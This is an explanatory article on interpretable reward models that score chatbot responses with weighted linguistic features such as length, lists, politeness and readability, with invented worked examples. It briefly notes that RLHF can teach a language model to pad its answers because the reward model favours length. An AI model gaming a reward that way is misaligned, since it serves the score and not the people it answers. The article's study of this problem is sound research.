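# Interpretable reward models built from linguistic features and what they reveal about human preferences

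## Preference comparisons and reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response, usually from a language model, and returns a numerical score. Developers fit it to records of human choices so that responses people preferred score higher than those they rejected. They then use the scores to train language models or to choose among several candidate answers. Most reward models are neural networks with up to billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why one response outscored another. Simpler reward models use properties that a short program can count, such as the number of words, list items or polite phrases in a response. Each property has one coefficient, called its weight, which readers can look up in a table. Researchers build these simpler models both to predict people's choices and to find out what drove them.

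### Preference pairs

Both kinds of reward model learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred response is only better than the alternative shown, and that sometimes both are wrong.

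Companies that train language models often pay their raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training recipe became the standard one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so a contractor could produce many comparisons from one reading. The training data covered about 33,000 prompts. Two contractors judging the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time.

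Other companies ask raters for a single comparison that includes how much better one response is, for example on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so raters must pick a side. Developers usually discard the degree of preference before training and keep only the winner. According to Lambert, even a smaller contract for such data can cost around $500,000, and no developer of an open model has yet released all of its human preference data along with its collection methods. Much of what outsiders know about raters therefore comes from a few public datasets and from volunteers.

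The best-known source of volunteer choices is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, two language models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people by January 2024, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports more than 10 million votes by June 2026. Unlike paid raters, who work from long written instructions about what counts as good, Arena's visitors have no instructions. Chiang and colleagues therefore chose pairwise voting, because they saw little hope of getting so many strangers to apply one grading scale.

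Raters can also score each response separately, say from 1 to 5. Researchers can analyse these ratings directly or turn them into preference pairs by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Since raters disagree so often, a useful model of their choices has to predict probabilities. The standard one dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. (Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s.) It gives every item a score $s$ and sets the probability that A beats B to

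$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the score difference, often written $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$.

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so A wins with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 101 and 100 also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap equals the log-odds of A winning, which is the natural logarithm of A's probability of winning divided by its probability of losing. In this example, 0.73 / 0.27 is about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.

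In practice, analysts start with the known results and look for the scores that make them most probable. Arena ranks language models this way, with one score per model. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French leaderboard, explains that the computation is an ordinary logistic regression. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the column for model A, −1 in the column for model B, and 0 in the columns for all other models. The fitted coefficients are the scores. Adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the analysts shift them to sum to zero.

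*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limits that come with this simplicity. The basic model cannot represent ties, so analysts either leave out tied votes or extend the model. It assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C, but real people do not always choose that way. It also reduces every quality to one number, so a safe but useless answer and a useful but risky one are placed on the same scale. Chiang and colleagues compute their margins of error with a method that remains valid when votes do not follow the model's formula exactly.

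### Neural reward models and RLHF

A leaderboard needs one score per language model. A reward model has to score individual responses, including ones that no rater has ever seen, so it must compute the score from the text. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry formula carries over with $r$ in place of $s$, and developers choose the parameters of $r$ to minimise the average, over all preference pairs, of

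$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher, it gave the actual outcome a 73% chance and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 point lower, it gave the outcome a 27% chance and the loss is 1.31. Training nudges the parameters towards the smaller figure, pair after pair.

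Developers usually build a neural reward model by adding a small final layer to an existing language model. The network converts the prompt and response together into a long list of internal numbers, which the final layer reduces to a single score. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters.

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its classic form has three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in the first step. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter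 model trained this way to GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

RLHF also amplifies whatever the reward model has learned by accident. A preference pair records which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the training objective never includes the qualities that decided a particular choice, so the model has to infer them from patterns across many pairs and may settle on surface patterns that merely correlate with winning. If raters happened to choose longer answers, the score may rise with length, and the language model will learn to write longer answers. A developer who suspects this cannot look inside the network and find a parameter for length.

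### Scores built from named features

A linear reward model replaces the network with a weighted sum:

$$r(x, y) = w_1 f_1(x, y) + w_2 f_2(x, y) + \dots + w_k f_k(x, y).$$

Each $f$ is a feature, a number computed from the response (sometimes together with the prompt), and each $w$ is its weight. With this sum in the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds that A beats B are the weighted sum of their feature differences, so anything the two responses share cancels out.

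Many of the features in this literature are surface features, which a program computes without judging whether the content is true or useful. Take a prompt that asks how to boil an egg until the yolk is firm, and two invented responses. Response A is a single line:

> Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water.

Response B contains the same instructions:

> Thank you for asking! Please follow these two steps:
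>
> - Boil the egg for ten minutes.
> - Then put the egg in cold water.
>
> I hope that helps!

Now suppose that someone has fitted a linear reward model and obtained the weights below, which are also invented.

| Feature | A | B | Difference (B − A) | Weight | Contribution to log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 11 | 26 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| List items | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
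| Courtesy words ("thank", "please") | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | | | 1.00 |

The gap is 1, so the model gives B a 73% chance of winning. The table shows that half of B's advantage comes from its list. With the other features held fixed, each additional list item adds 0.25 to the log-odds.

Anyone can inspect and change this arithmetic, which is an advantage over a neural network. A developer who thinks courtesy should not count can set its weight to zero. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Constitutions to Control* that changing priorities with ordinary preference data generally means collecting new judgments.

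A linear reward model is interpretable only if its features are too. *From Weights to Words* (2026) starts from a weighted sum, but its features come from a language encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers. The individual numbers have no names, so readers can't interpret the weights until someone translates them into words.

The linear model misses errors that don't change its feature counts. In the egg example, changing "ten minutes" to "two minutes" in response B leaves every count in the table, and therefore the score, the same, although the yolk will now be runny. A neural reward model might detect the error because it processes the text itself. One remedy is to add model-scored features, for which a language model rates qualities such as accuracy or tone. Gaebler and colleagues did this on a large scale, using a language model to turn the published constitution for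 Claude, Anthropic's statement of how its model should behave, into 329 criteria. They then built a linear reward from 89 of them. On a test of helpfulness and harmfulness, two of their three versions agreed with established neural reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another. The third agreed less often, and agreement was lower on the other tests. The weights in such a model are visible, but the ratings they multiply come from another opaque network.

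A second limitation is that the weights are fixed. In the table, each word adds 0.02 to the score whatever the question was. People do not seem to judge that way. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants rated several responses in a conversation, and the weight on response length was larger when the prompt was longer. A linear model can express this only if its builder adds a feature that multiplies the two lengths, whereas a neural network can learn such dependencies without anyone specifying them.

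In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs from Anthropic. They measured success by the chance that a preferred response outscores a rejected one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All ten models scored below 0.74 when given only the text. When Oprea and Bâra added four named features (response length, signs of refusal, a toxicity score, and the similarity of the response to the prompt), the best score rose to 0.84. The network in this hybrid model could still combine what it extracted from the text with the four features, so the weights on those features only partly explain the model's scores. But the result suggests that a few simple measurements carry information about human choices that large networks can fail to extract from the text.

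### What a weight might mean

Suppose the 0.25 weight on list items came from a million real votes. Any of three explanations could account for it. The most obvious is that people like lists. Another is that voters were rewarding accuracy, and the language models that write the most accurate answers happen to use more lists. The third is that voters wanted an answer they could follow step by step, and a list was the usual way to get one.

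*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* surveyed participants about their priorities and compared their answers with the ratings they gave. Length, which the survey had not asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings among responses to the same prompt, after controlling for which language model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. Perhaps people like long answers. Another explanation, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is that a longer response is more likely to contain what the rater was looking for.

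A reward model's weight on a surface feature such as length may not show what people want. If raters value length itself, training a language model to write more will please them. But if they value what longer answers tend to contain, the same training can produce padding that the reward model still scores highly.

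## Building a reward model from text features

The builder of a linear reward model first decides how to measure each text feature. Length, for example, can be measured as the number of words, the number of tokens, or the logarithm of either, and the same votes give a different weight in each case. The builder then computes the features for both responses in each preference pair, takes the differences, and fits a logistic regression that predicts which response the rater preferred.

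### Measuring the text

The measurements should cover only what the rater saw before voting. On Compar:IA, the French government's leaderboard, 11.2% of conversations continued after the vote, so *What Wins a Vote?* excludes everything that came later. It also excludes the hidden reasoning that some language models produce before their final answer.

Most studies measure length in words or in tokens, the chunks of text (often a word or part of one) that language models process. Even a word count depends on the program that splits the text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) used 14 countable features to tell AI-written text from human writing, with a word splitter that treats each punctuation mark as a word. The one-line egg response, "Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water", has 11 words by the usual count and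 13 by this one, which includes the comma and the final full stop.

Character features are shares of all the characters in a response. The egg line has 51 characters including spaces. One is a capital letter (2.0%) and two are punctuation marks (3.9%). Writing "10" instead of "ten" would raise the share of digits from zero to 4%. The share of non-alphabetic characters combines digits, punctuation, spaces and symbols, and is high in code and tables. Some researchers count numbers rather than individual digits, usually as a rough sign of factual detail, although the counts don't show whether the numbers are right. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), quantitative detail is the combined count of numbers and percentages. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, informational density is the number of numerals and mid-sentence capitalised words per 100 words.

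Computing part-of-speech ratios requires a tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The tagger has to use the surrounding words, since "water" is a noun in "cold water" and a verb in "water the plants". Two of the 11 words in the egg line are nouns ("minutes" and "water"), so its noun share is 18%.

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and words. The Flesch Reading Ease score, published in 1948, is

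$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}.$$

Most texts score between 0 and 100, according to *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024), where readability is one of several candidate predictors of preference. The maximum is 121.22, for a text made up of one-word sentences of one syllable each. The egg line scores 96. The SMOG index estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, and counts only words of three or more syllables:

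$$3.1291 + 1.0430 \times \sqrt{30 \times \frac{\text{words of three or more syllables}}{\text{sentences}}}.$$

Flesch scores are higher for easier text and SMOG scores are higher for harder text, so a reward model that favors simple prose gives Flesch a positive weight and SMOG a negative one. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, computed both scores for responses on Arena and found an average Flesch score of 46.6 and an average SMOG score of 12.7, which is about the level of the end of secondary school.

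These formulas were designed for continuous prose, and lists can distort their scores. The longer egg response, which contains two list items, scores 103 on the Flesch formula. Without full stops after those items, which many people omit, a program that looks for end punctuation would count two sentences instead of four, and the score would drop to 96. The formula's constants also suit only English, so *What Wins a Vote?* uses a version that Kandel and Moles recalibrated for French in its analysis of French votes.

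Lexical diversity measures how varied a vocabulary is. The oldest version, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because common words such as "the" recur. The moving-average version avoids this by computing the ratio inside a sliding window, which is 50 tokens wide in the French study, and averaging the results. Another alternative is the measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD), which Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis described in 2010. A program reads through the text, tracking the type-token ratio. Each time the ratio falls to 0.72, the program counts one stretch and starts again from the next word. MTLD is the total number of words divided by the number of stretches, with an unfinished stretch at the end counted as a fraction. The program does this forwards and backwards and averages the two results.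 An MTLD of 80 means that the ratio takes 80 words on average to fall to 0.72.

The choice between these measures can reverse a result. The one-line egg response looks more varied than the longer one by type-token ratio (0.91 against 0.88) but less varied by MTLD (34 against 63), although both texts are too short for MTLD because neither completes a stretch. In a single model fitted to the French votes, the plain type-token ratio has a negative weight and the moving-average version has a positive one. The moving-average version is the better guide to vocabulary because, in these data, it is almost unrelated to total length and agrees closely with MTLD. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* uses MTLD, but its median response is only 57 words long, so many of the scores probably rest on a single unfinished stretch.

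### Politeness, hedging and formatting

Automatic politeness scores go back to Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*. They collected requests between Wikipedia editors and requests posted on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Five people rated each of more than 10,000 requests on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite". The researchers then used word lists and a parser, which works out the grammatical relations between words, to identify 20 markers of politeness or rudeness. Their list of hedging verbs, for example, came from the linguist Ken Hyland.

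For each marker, they computed the average politeness of the Wikipedia requests that contained it, on a scale where the average request scores 0 and the standard deviation is 0.7. Expressions of gratitude scored 0.87 and compliments such as "nice work so far" scored 0.78. Hedges scored 0.14, while phrases that insist on a fact, such as "in fact", scored −0.38. "Please" scored 0.49 in the middle of a sentence but −0.30 at the start, presumably because there it tends to introduce a command. The longer egg response includes "Please follow these two steps", which would count as courteous in a simple word count but as slightly rude under the 2013 scores.

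Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues also trained a classifier on these markers and on individual words. After training on Wikipedia requests, it separated the politest quarter of requests from the least polite quarter with 84% accuracy on Wikipedia and 68% on Stack Exchange. People scored 87% and 81% on the same tasks. All the rated requests were two sentences long and ended in a question mark. Chatbot answers are usually longer and ask nothing of the reader, so they differ from Wikipedia requests more than Stack Exchange requests do. Researchers who apply these markers to chatbot answers should first check them against human ratings of such answers.

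Word lists for hedging contain items such as "might", "perhaps" and "it seems". They are quick and transparent, but they can count the month of May as a hedge and miss tentative writing that uses none of the listed words. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* used similar phrase rules to search participants' written comments for requests for shorter answers. An independent reader agreed with 77% of the detections, but the rules found only about 22% of the requests. Caoui used a language model instead of a word list to label each response as assertive, neutral or tentative.

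Formatting is easier to count because chatbots mark it with a small set of symbols known as Markdown. A line that starts with one to six hash signs and a space is a heading. A line that starts with a hyphen, an asterisk, a plus sign or a number and full stop is a list item. Text between double asterisks is bold. Pattern-matching rules find each of these, as well as code blocks and emoji. The program counts formatting in the raw text, so if a website doesn't render Markdown, the program will count bold where raters saw asterisks.

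### Comparing the two responses

The simplest comparison subtracts B's value from A's, but for length this ignores how large the difference is relative to the answers. *Does style matter?*, a blog post by LMSYS, which then ran Arena, gives the example of two pairs of answers, one with 520 and 500 tokens and the other with 40 and 20. The difference is 20 tokens in both pairs, although the first two answers are about equally long and the 40-token answer is twice as long as the 20-token one. LMSYS therefore divided the difference by the sum of the two lengths. Another solution is the log ratio, the difference between the logarithms of the two lengths.

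| Tokens in A and B | Raw difference | Difference divided by sum | Log ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 520 and 500 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The two relative measures depend only on how many times longer A is, so each has the same value in the top and bottom rows. They differ for extreme pairs, because the difference divided by the sum cannot exceed 1, while the log ratio keeps growing.

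Zero counts cause problems both for dividing the difference by the sum and for taking logarithms. If A has one emoji and B has none, the difference divided by the sum is 1, the same as if A had fifty. If neither has any, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the analyst has to set the result to zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers who use logs usually add one to the count first. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* does this for lists, refusals and several kinds of phrase.

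A stronger reason to prefer raw differences or log ratios is that a reward model must score each response on its own. The weight times the log ratio of the lengths splits into a term for A minus the same kind of term for B, so each response has its own score. The difference divided by the sum cannot be split this way, so A's credit for length depends on the response it is compared with. This is fine for a leaderboard, which only compares pairs, but a developer cannot use it to score a single answer.

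Whichever comparison analysts choose, they usually then divide it by its standard deviation across all pairs. Each weight is then the change in log-odds for a one-standard-deviation difference, so the weight on length can be compared with the weight on, say, punctuation share. Not subtracting the average as well is safest, because two identical responses then still differ by 0. Weights from different studies may still not be comparable. LMSYS standardised relative differences and the French study standardised raw ones, so "one standard deviation of length" means something different in each. For most of its models, the French study also cut off the most extreme 1% of differences at either end, to stop a few huge gaps from dominating the fit.

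Counts and ratios behave differently here, as the two egg responses show.

| Measure | One-line response | Response with list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 11 | 26 |
| Nouns | 2 | 5 |
| Noun share | 18% | 19% |
| Different words | 10 | 23 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Longer responses contain more nouns, more commas and more of almost everything else, so a noun count is largely a second measure of length. If a regression includes noun count but not length, the noun coefficient will reflect whatever length predicts. Dividing each count by the number of words removes most of this dependence on length, but it makes the values erratic for short responses, since a single numeral is 9% of an 11-word answer and 0.2% of a 500-word answer.

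Part-of-speech shares cause another problem because they add up to one. If A has a larger share of nouns than B, it must have a smaller share of something else, so the differences across all the classes add up to zero. Adding the same number to every weight therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. For example, weights of 2 for nouns, 5 for verbs and 3 for everything else give the same predictions as weights of −1, 2 and 0. Infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well, so the software either fails or returns an arbitrary one. The usual remedy is to leave one class out, which fixes its weight at zero. The noun weight is then −1 if "everything else" is left out and −3 if verbs are. Both are correct because each compares nouns with the omitted class, so a published noun weight means little unless the study states which class it omitted.

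Features that overlap almost completely cause nearly as much trouble. Shan and colleagues began with 26 features and removed any that could be calculated from others or had a correlation above 0.9 with another feature. They also removed features with a variance inflation factor above 10, meaning that the other features together explain more than 90% of its variation. They dropped Flesch Reading Ease but kept the similar Gunning Fog index.

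### Fitting the weights

Researchers were explaining paired comparisons by the properties of the things compared long before chatbots existed. In *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model*, Springall (1973) replaced the separate Bradley-Terry score for each item with a weighted sum of its measured properties, the same formula as a linear reward model, and applied this to a food-tasting experiment. In *Paired Comparison, Triple Comparison, and Ranking Experiments as Generalized Linear Models*, Critchlow and Fligner (1991) showed that such models, including versions with ties and order effects, belong to the same statistical family as logistic regression, so researchers could fit them with standard software.

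Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, illustrates the method with 303 students in Vienna, who compared six foreign universities two at a time. The fitted weights show that students generally preferred universities outside the Latin countries, but those who knew French, Italian or Spanish leaned towards the university where people spoke that language. Knowing French matters because it favours Paris over the others. A trait that affects all universities equally, such as the student's age, would cancel out. Likewise, a reward model can't use prompt length by itself, because both responses answer the same prompt.

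For preference pairs the full equation is

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_k d_k + (m_A - m_B),$$

where each $d$ is the standardised difference on one feature. The $m$ terms are optional scores for the language models that wrote the responses. Software searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. This problem has a single best solution as long as no feature is redundant, so two analysts with the same data and settings will get the same weights, which is not true of a neural network. The equation has no constant term, because two identical responses should each win half the time. Analysts who suspect that raters favour the response on the left can add one, just as sports statisticians add a term for home advantage. The French study had no need of it, since the left-hand response won 49.94% of the decisive votes.

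Without the $m$ terms, a feature's weight also reflects any differences between language models that correlate with that feature. In the French data, an increase of one standard deviation in average sentence length was associated with 23.7% higher odds of winning, but only 2.3% higher odds after the researchers added model terms. Models that win often also tend to write long sentences, so sentence length predicted little more once each model had its own score. The terms absorb only what is constant across a model's answers, so they reduce bias from omitted variables but don't eliminate it. Arena uses this combination of model scores and feature weights for its adjusted rankings, and released the code under its former name, LMArena.

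A response written by a person or a new language model has no $m$ term. To score such a response, a developer can fit the reward model with the $m$ terms and then ignore them, so that the reward depends only on the features. This reward usually predicts choices less well than the full model, but including the terms during fitting makes the feature weights reflect less of the general quality of the language models that use those features.

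### Ties, penalties and margins of error

Arena's visitors often decline to pick a winner. In the English-language data that Caoui analysed, 17.2% of votes were ties and another 14.7% were "both bad". Many analyses, including the French study, drop these votes. Others count each tie as half a win for each side. A more careful approach adds a threshold, so that the rater picks a winner only if one response seems better by more than a certain amount. Cattelan compares the last two methods on the university data, using a normal curve in place of the logistic one. With ties as half-wins, London has a 66% chance of beating Paris. The threshold version gives London 61%, Paris 28% and a tie 11%.

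Dropping ties can distort the weights, depending on how the ties arise. In Roger Davidson's 1970 model, ties leave the odds between A and B unchanged, so dropping them only loses data. If raters instead follow the logistic model but call a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold, the remaining votes come disproportionately from pairs with a clear winner, and the weights come out somewhat too large.

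Small datasets also need regularisation. Suppose only three responses contain a table and all three won. The best-fitting weight on tables is then infinite. Cattelan describes the same problem for a player who has never lost a match. Regularisation solves it by adding a penalty for large weights, usually the sum of their squares, to the quantity the software minimises. Shan and colleagues used this penalty. The French study, with 127,092 votes in its largest model and 13 features, used no penalty. A penalty pulls every weight towards zero and spreads credit among overlapping features, so the weights describe the data a little less directly. Its effect also depends on the features' units, which is another reason to standardise them first.

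Each weight needs a standard error, which measures how much the weight would vary if someone repeated the study with new data. The usual formula treats every vote as independent, but 100 votes from one rater who loves lists provide much less information about people in general than one vote each from 100 raters. Clustered standard errors account for this by grouping each person's votes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, in which 1,396 people rated about 21 responses each, clusters its standard errors by participant. Compar:IA's public data do not identify voters, so researchers cannot cluster by voter there. The French researchers instead used the bootstrap, redrawing their votes at random 1,000 times and refitting the model each time. This treats votes by the same person as independent, so the margins of error may be too narrow.

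Finally, the builder tests the model on held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and accuracy near 100% should not be expected because raters often disagree with one another. Shan and colleagues trained on 80% of their texts, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. If the aim is to predict the choices of new people, the test set should consist of people who were not in the training set. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* tests on new participants in this way, and computes the standard deviations used for scaling only from the training participants.

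Held-out accuracy also helps show whether a large weight matters. Shan and colleagues shuffled one feature's values among the texts, retrained their classifier, and recorded how far accuracy fell. Several features with large weights made little difference, likely in part because features overlap and the remaining ones can supply the same information. In preference data, rarity can have the same effect, since a feature that occurs in one response out of a thousand can greatly change that response's score but hardly change overall accuracy.

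### A worked example

Suppose someone has fitted a model with four features and wants to predict the choice between responses A and B. All the numbers are invented. The weights are per standard deviation, and a positive difference means A has more of the feature.

| Feature | Weight | Standardised difference (A − B) | Contribution to log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
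| Length | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.300 | 1.35 |
| Digit share | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.025 | 0.98 |
| Noun share | −0.08 | 0.5 | −0.040 | 0.96 |
| Politeness | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.100 | 1.11 |
| Total | | | 0.335 | 1.40 |

The logistic function turns the total of 0.335 into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.335}} \approx 0.58.$$

Length has the largest effect and would alone give A a 57% chance of being preferred. Politeness would raise that to 60%. The other two features lower it to 58%, because A has fewer digits, which raters in this example like, and a higher share of nouns, which they dislike. If the responses had been equally long but otherwise differed in the same way, A's chance would have been 51%.

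The last column gives the same information in the form many studies report. A log-odds contribution of 0.30 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.30}$, or 1.35, so a paper might report the length weight as "+35% odds per standard deviation". If the probability starts at 50%, this raises it to 57%, an increase of 7 percentage points rather than 35.

To convert a standardised weight back into familiar units, a reader needs the standard deviation. If the weight on the difference in length is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 150 words, each extra word is worth 0.002. With a standard deviation of 30 words, the same weight makes each extra word worth 0.01. Readers can't do this conversion when a study publishes standardised weights without the standard deviations.

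### Beyond a weighted sum

A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, but builders can let one feature's weight depend on another feature by adding interactions, which are products of two features. Suppose response length has a weight of 0.30 and its interaction with prompt length has a weight of 0.10, with both lengths measured in standard deviations from the mean. The weight on response length is then 0.30 for a prompt of average length, 0.40 for a prompt one standard deviation longer, and 0.20 for a prompt one standard deviation shorter. Readers can still follow one interaction, but a model with 12 features has 66 possible pairs.

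A test for an interaction between two features should multiply them within each response and then take the difference between the responses. The French researchers wanted to know whether bold text matters more in answers that also have headings, but they multiplied the difference in bold by the difference in headings. They did the same for the nine other pairs of formatting features and found no significant interaction after correcting for the number of tests. Swapping A and B reverses both differences and leaves their product unchanged. When chance decides which response appears on the left, the estimated effect of that product should therefore be near zero whether or not the features interact. Their null result does not settle whether formatting features interact.

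Weights can also depend on what the prompt is about. Caoui summarised each prompt as a short list of numbers that capture its meaning and let the weights vary with those numbers. Complex language then had a positive weight for mathematics and coding prompts and a negative one for most requests for practical guidance, a pattern that a single average would hide. But because each prompt has its own set of weights, a reader can only look at averages or distributions rather than a single table. Simple prompt interactions are easier to report. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a standard deviation of extra response length added 5.56 points on a 100-point rating scale, plus 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length.

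A feature may also have diminishing returns. Using the log of length allows for this but fixes the shape of the curve. For more flexibility, builders can replace the feature's single weight with a smooth curve called a spline, though readers then have to interpret a graph instead of a number. Cattelan cautions that estimating these curves reliably may require large datasets.

Boosted trees go further because they can capture thresholds and interactions that nobody specified. A decision tree makes a prediction from a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether A is more than 50 words longer than B and whether B has a list. Boosting adds up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, each of which corrects some of the remaining errors. The resulting model doesn't automatically treat A and B alike, so *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* trained the trees on every pair in both orders. In that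 study, moving from the linear model to a stronger model shared by all participants raised held-out accuracy by 1.11 percentage points, which is a modest gain for giving up the linear model's weights, at least with features of this kind.

Researchers who use such models need extra tools to explain them, commonly SHAP, which estimates a feature's contribution to one prediction by averaging how much the output changes when the feature is added to different combinations of the others. Oprea and Bâra used SHAP for their hybrid of a neural network and four named features. One term in their formula gives each named feature a fixed weight, but another multiplies the features by the network's internal numbers. The value of an extra word therefore depends on the whole text, and SHAP can describe it for only one text at a time.

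The features in the weighted sum can also be scores from a language model. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) is an early example of a reward built entirely from such scores, and LMArena added a five-level sentiment label to its own list of style features. These scores need precautions that word counts don't. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used a language model to compare pairs of texts on a fixed list of qualities. It showed the two texts in random order and withheld which model had written them and how other judges had voted. Two language models may disagree about which text is more informative, while a word count is always the same under the same counting rules. If the scoring model is also biased toward long answers, its informativeness scores will rise with length, and the reward model will give informativeness some of the weight that belongs to length.

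## What a fitted weight can and cannot identify

A logistic regression always returns a table of weights, but an analyst cannot answer every question about raters from preference pairs, however many votes they collect. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, which is how *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses the term. Some quantities in a reward model are not identifiable, and others are identifiable only under assumptions about why responses differ, which an analyst cannot confirm from the votes alone.

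### Prompt offsets and scale

Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so their votes don't show how an answer to one prompt compares with an answer to another. The model's predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so a developer could add 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt about eggs without changing any prediction. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) includes a short proof that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, even when raters rank more than two responses. If an answer about eggs scores 12 and an answer about taxes scores 5, the scores don't show that the egg answer is better.

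When two responses to the same prompt are compared, the prompt's effect does not cancel if the prompt changes how much a feature is worth. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that prompts usually do change this. A different mix of prompts would then give the feature a different fitted weight.

The scale of the weights is also arbitrary. Suppose a rater's impression of the difference between two responses is a weighted sum of feature differences plus random noise, and $s$ measures the spread of that noise. Then

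$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_k d_k}{s}\right).$$

Doubling the noise scale $s$ and every weight $w$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the votes determine only the ratio of each weight to the noise. The software sets $s$ to 1. If two groups care equally about length but one chooses twice as erratically, fitting each group separately might give a length weight of 0.30 for the steadier group and 0.15 for the other. Someone comparing these weights would wrongly conclude that the erratic raters care half as much about length. Comparing the ratio of the length weight to the politeness weight in each group is safer, because noise of this kind shrinks both weights by the same factor.

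Ratios mislead too if raters notice some differences more easily than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing A as

$$\eta + \beta \times (\text{value of A} - \text{value of B}),$$

where "value" is what the rater would conclude after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention the rater gives the comparison, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as picking the more familiar format. If $\beta$ is the same for every pair, it only rescales the weights. But people can see at a glance which answer is longer, while checking a factual claim takes work. A vote that splits 50–50 may mean that two responses are equally good or that the difference between them is hard to spot. A small weight on accuracy is therefore ambiguous in the same way, and Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults.

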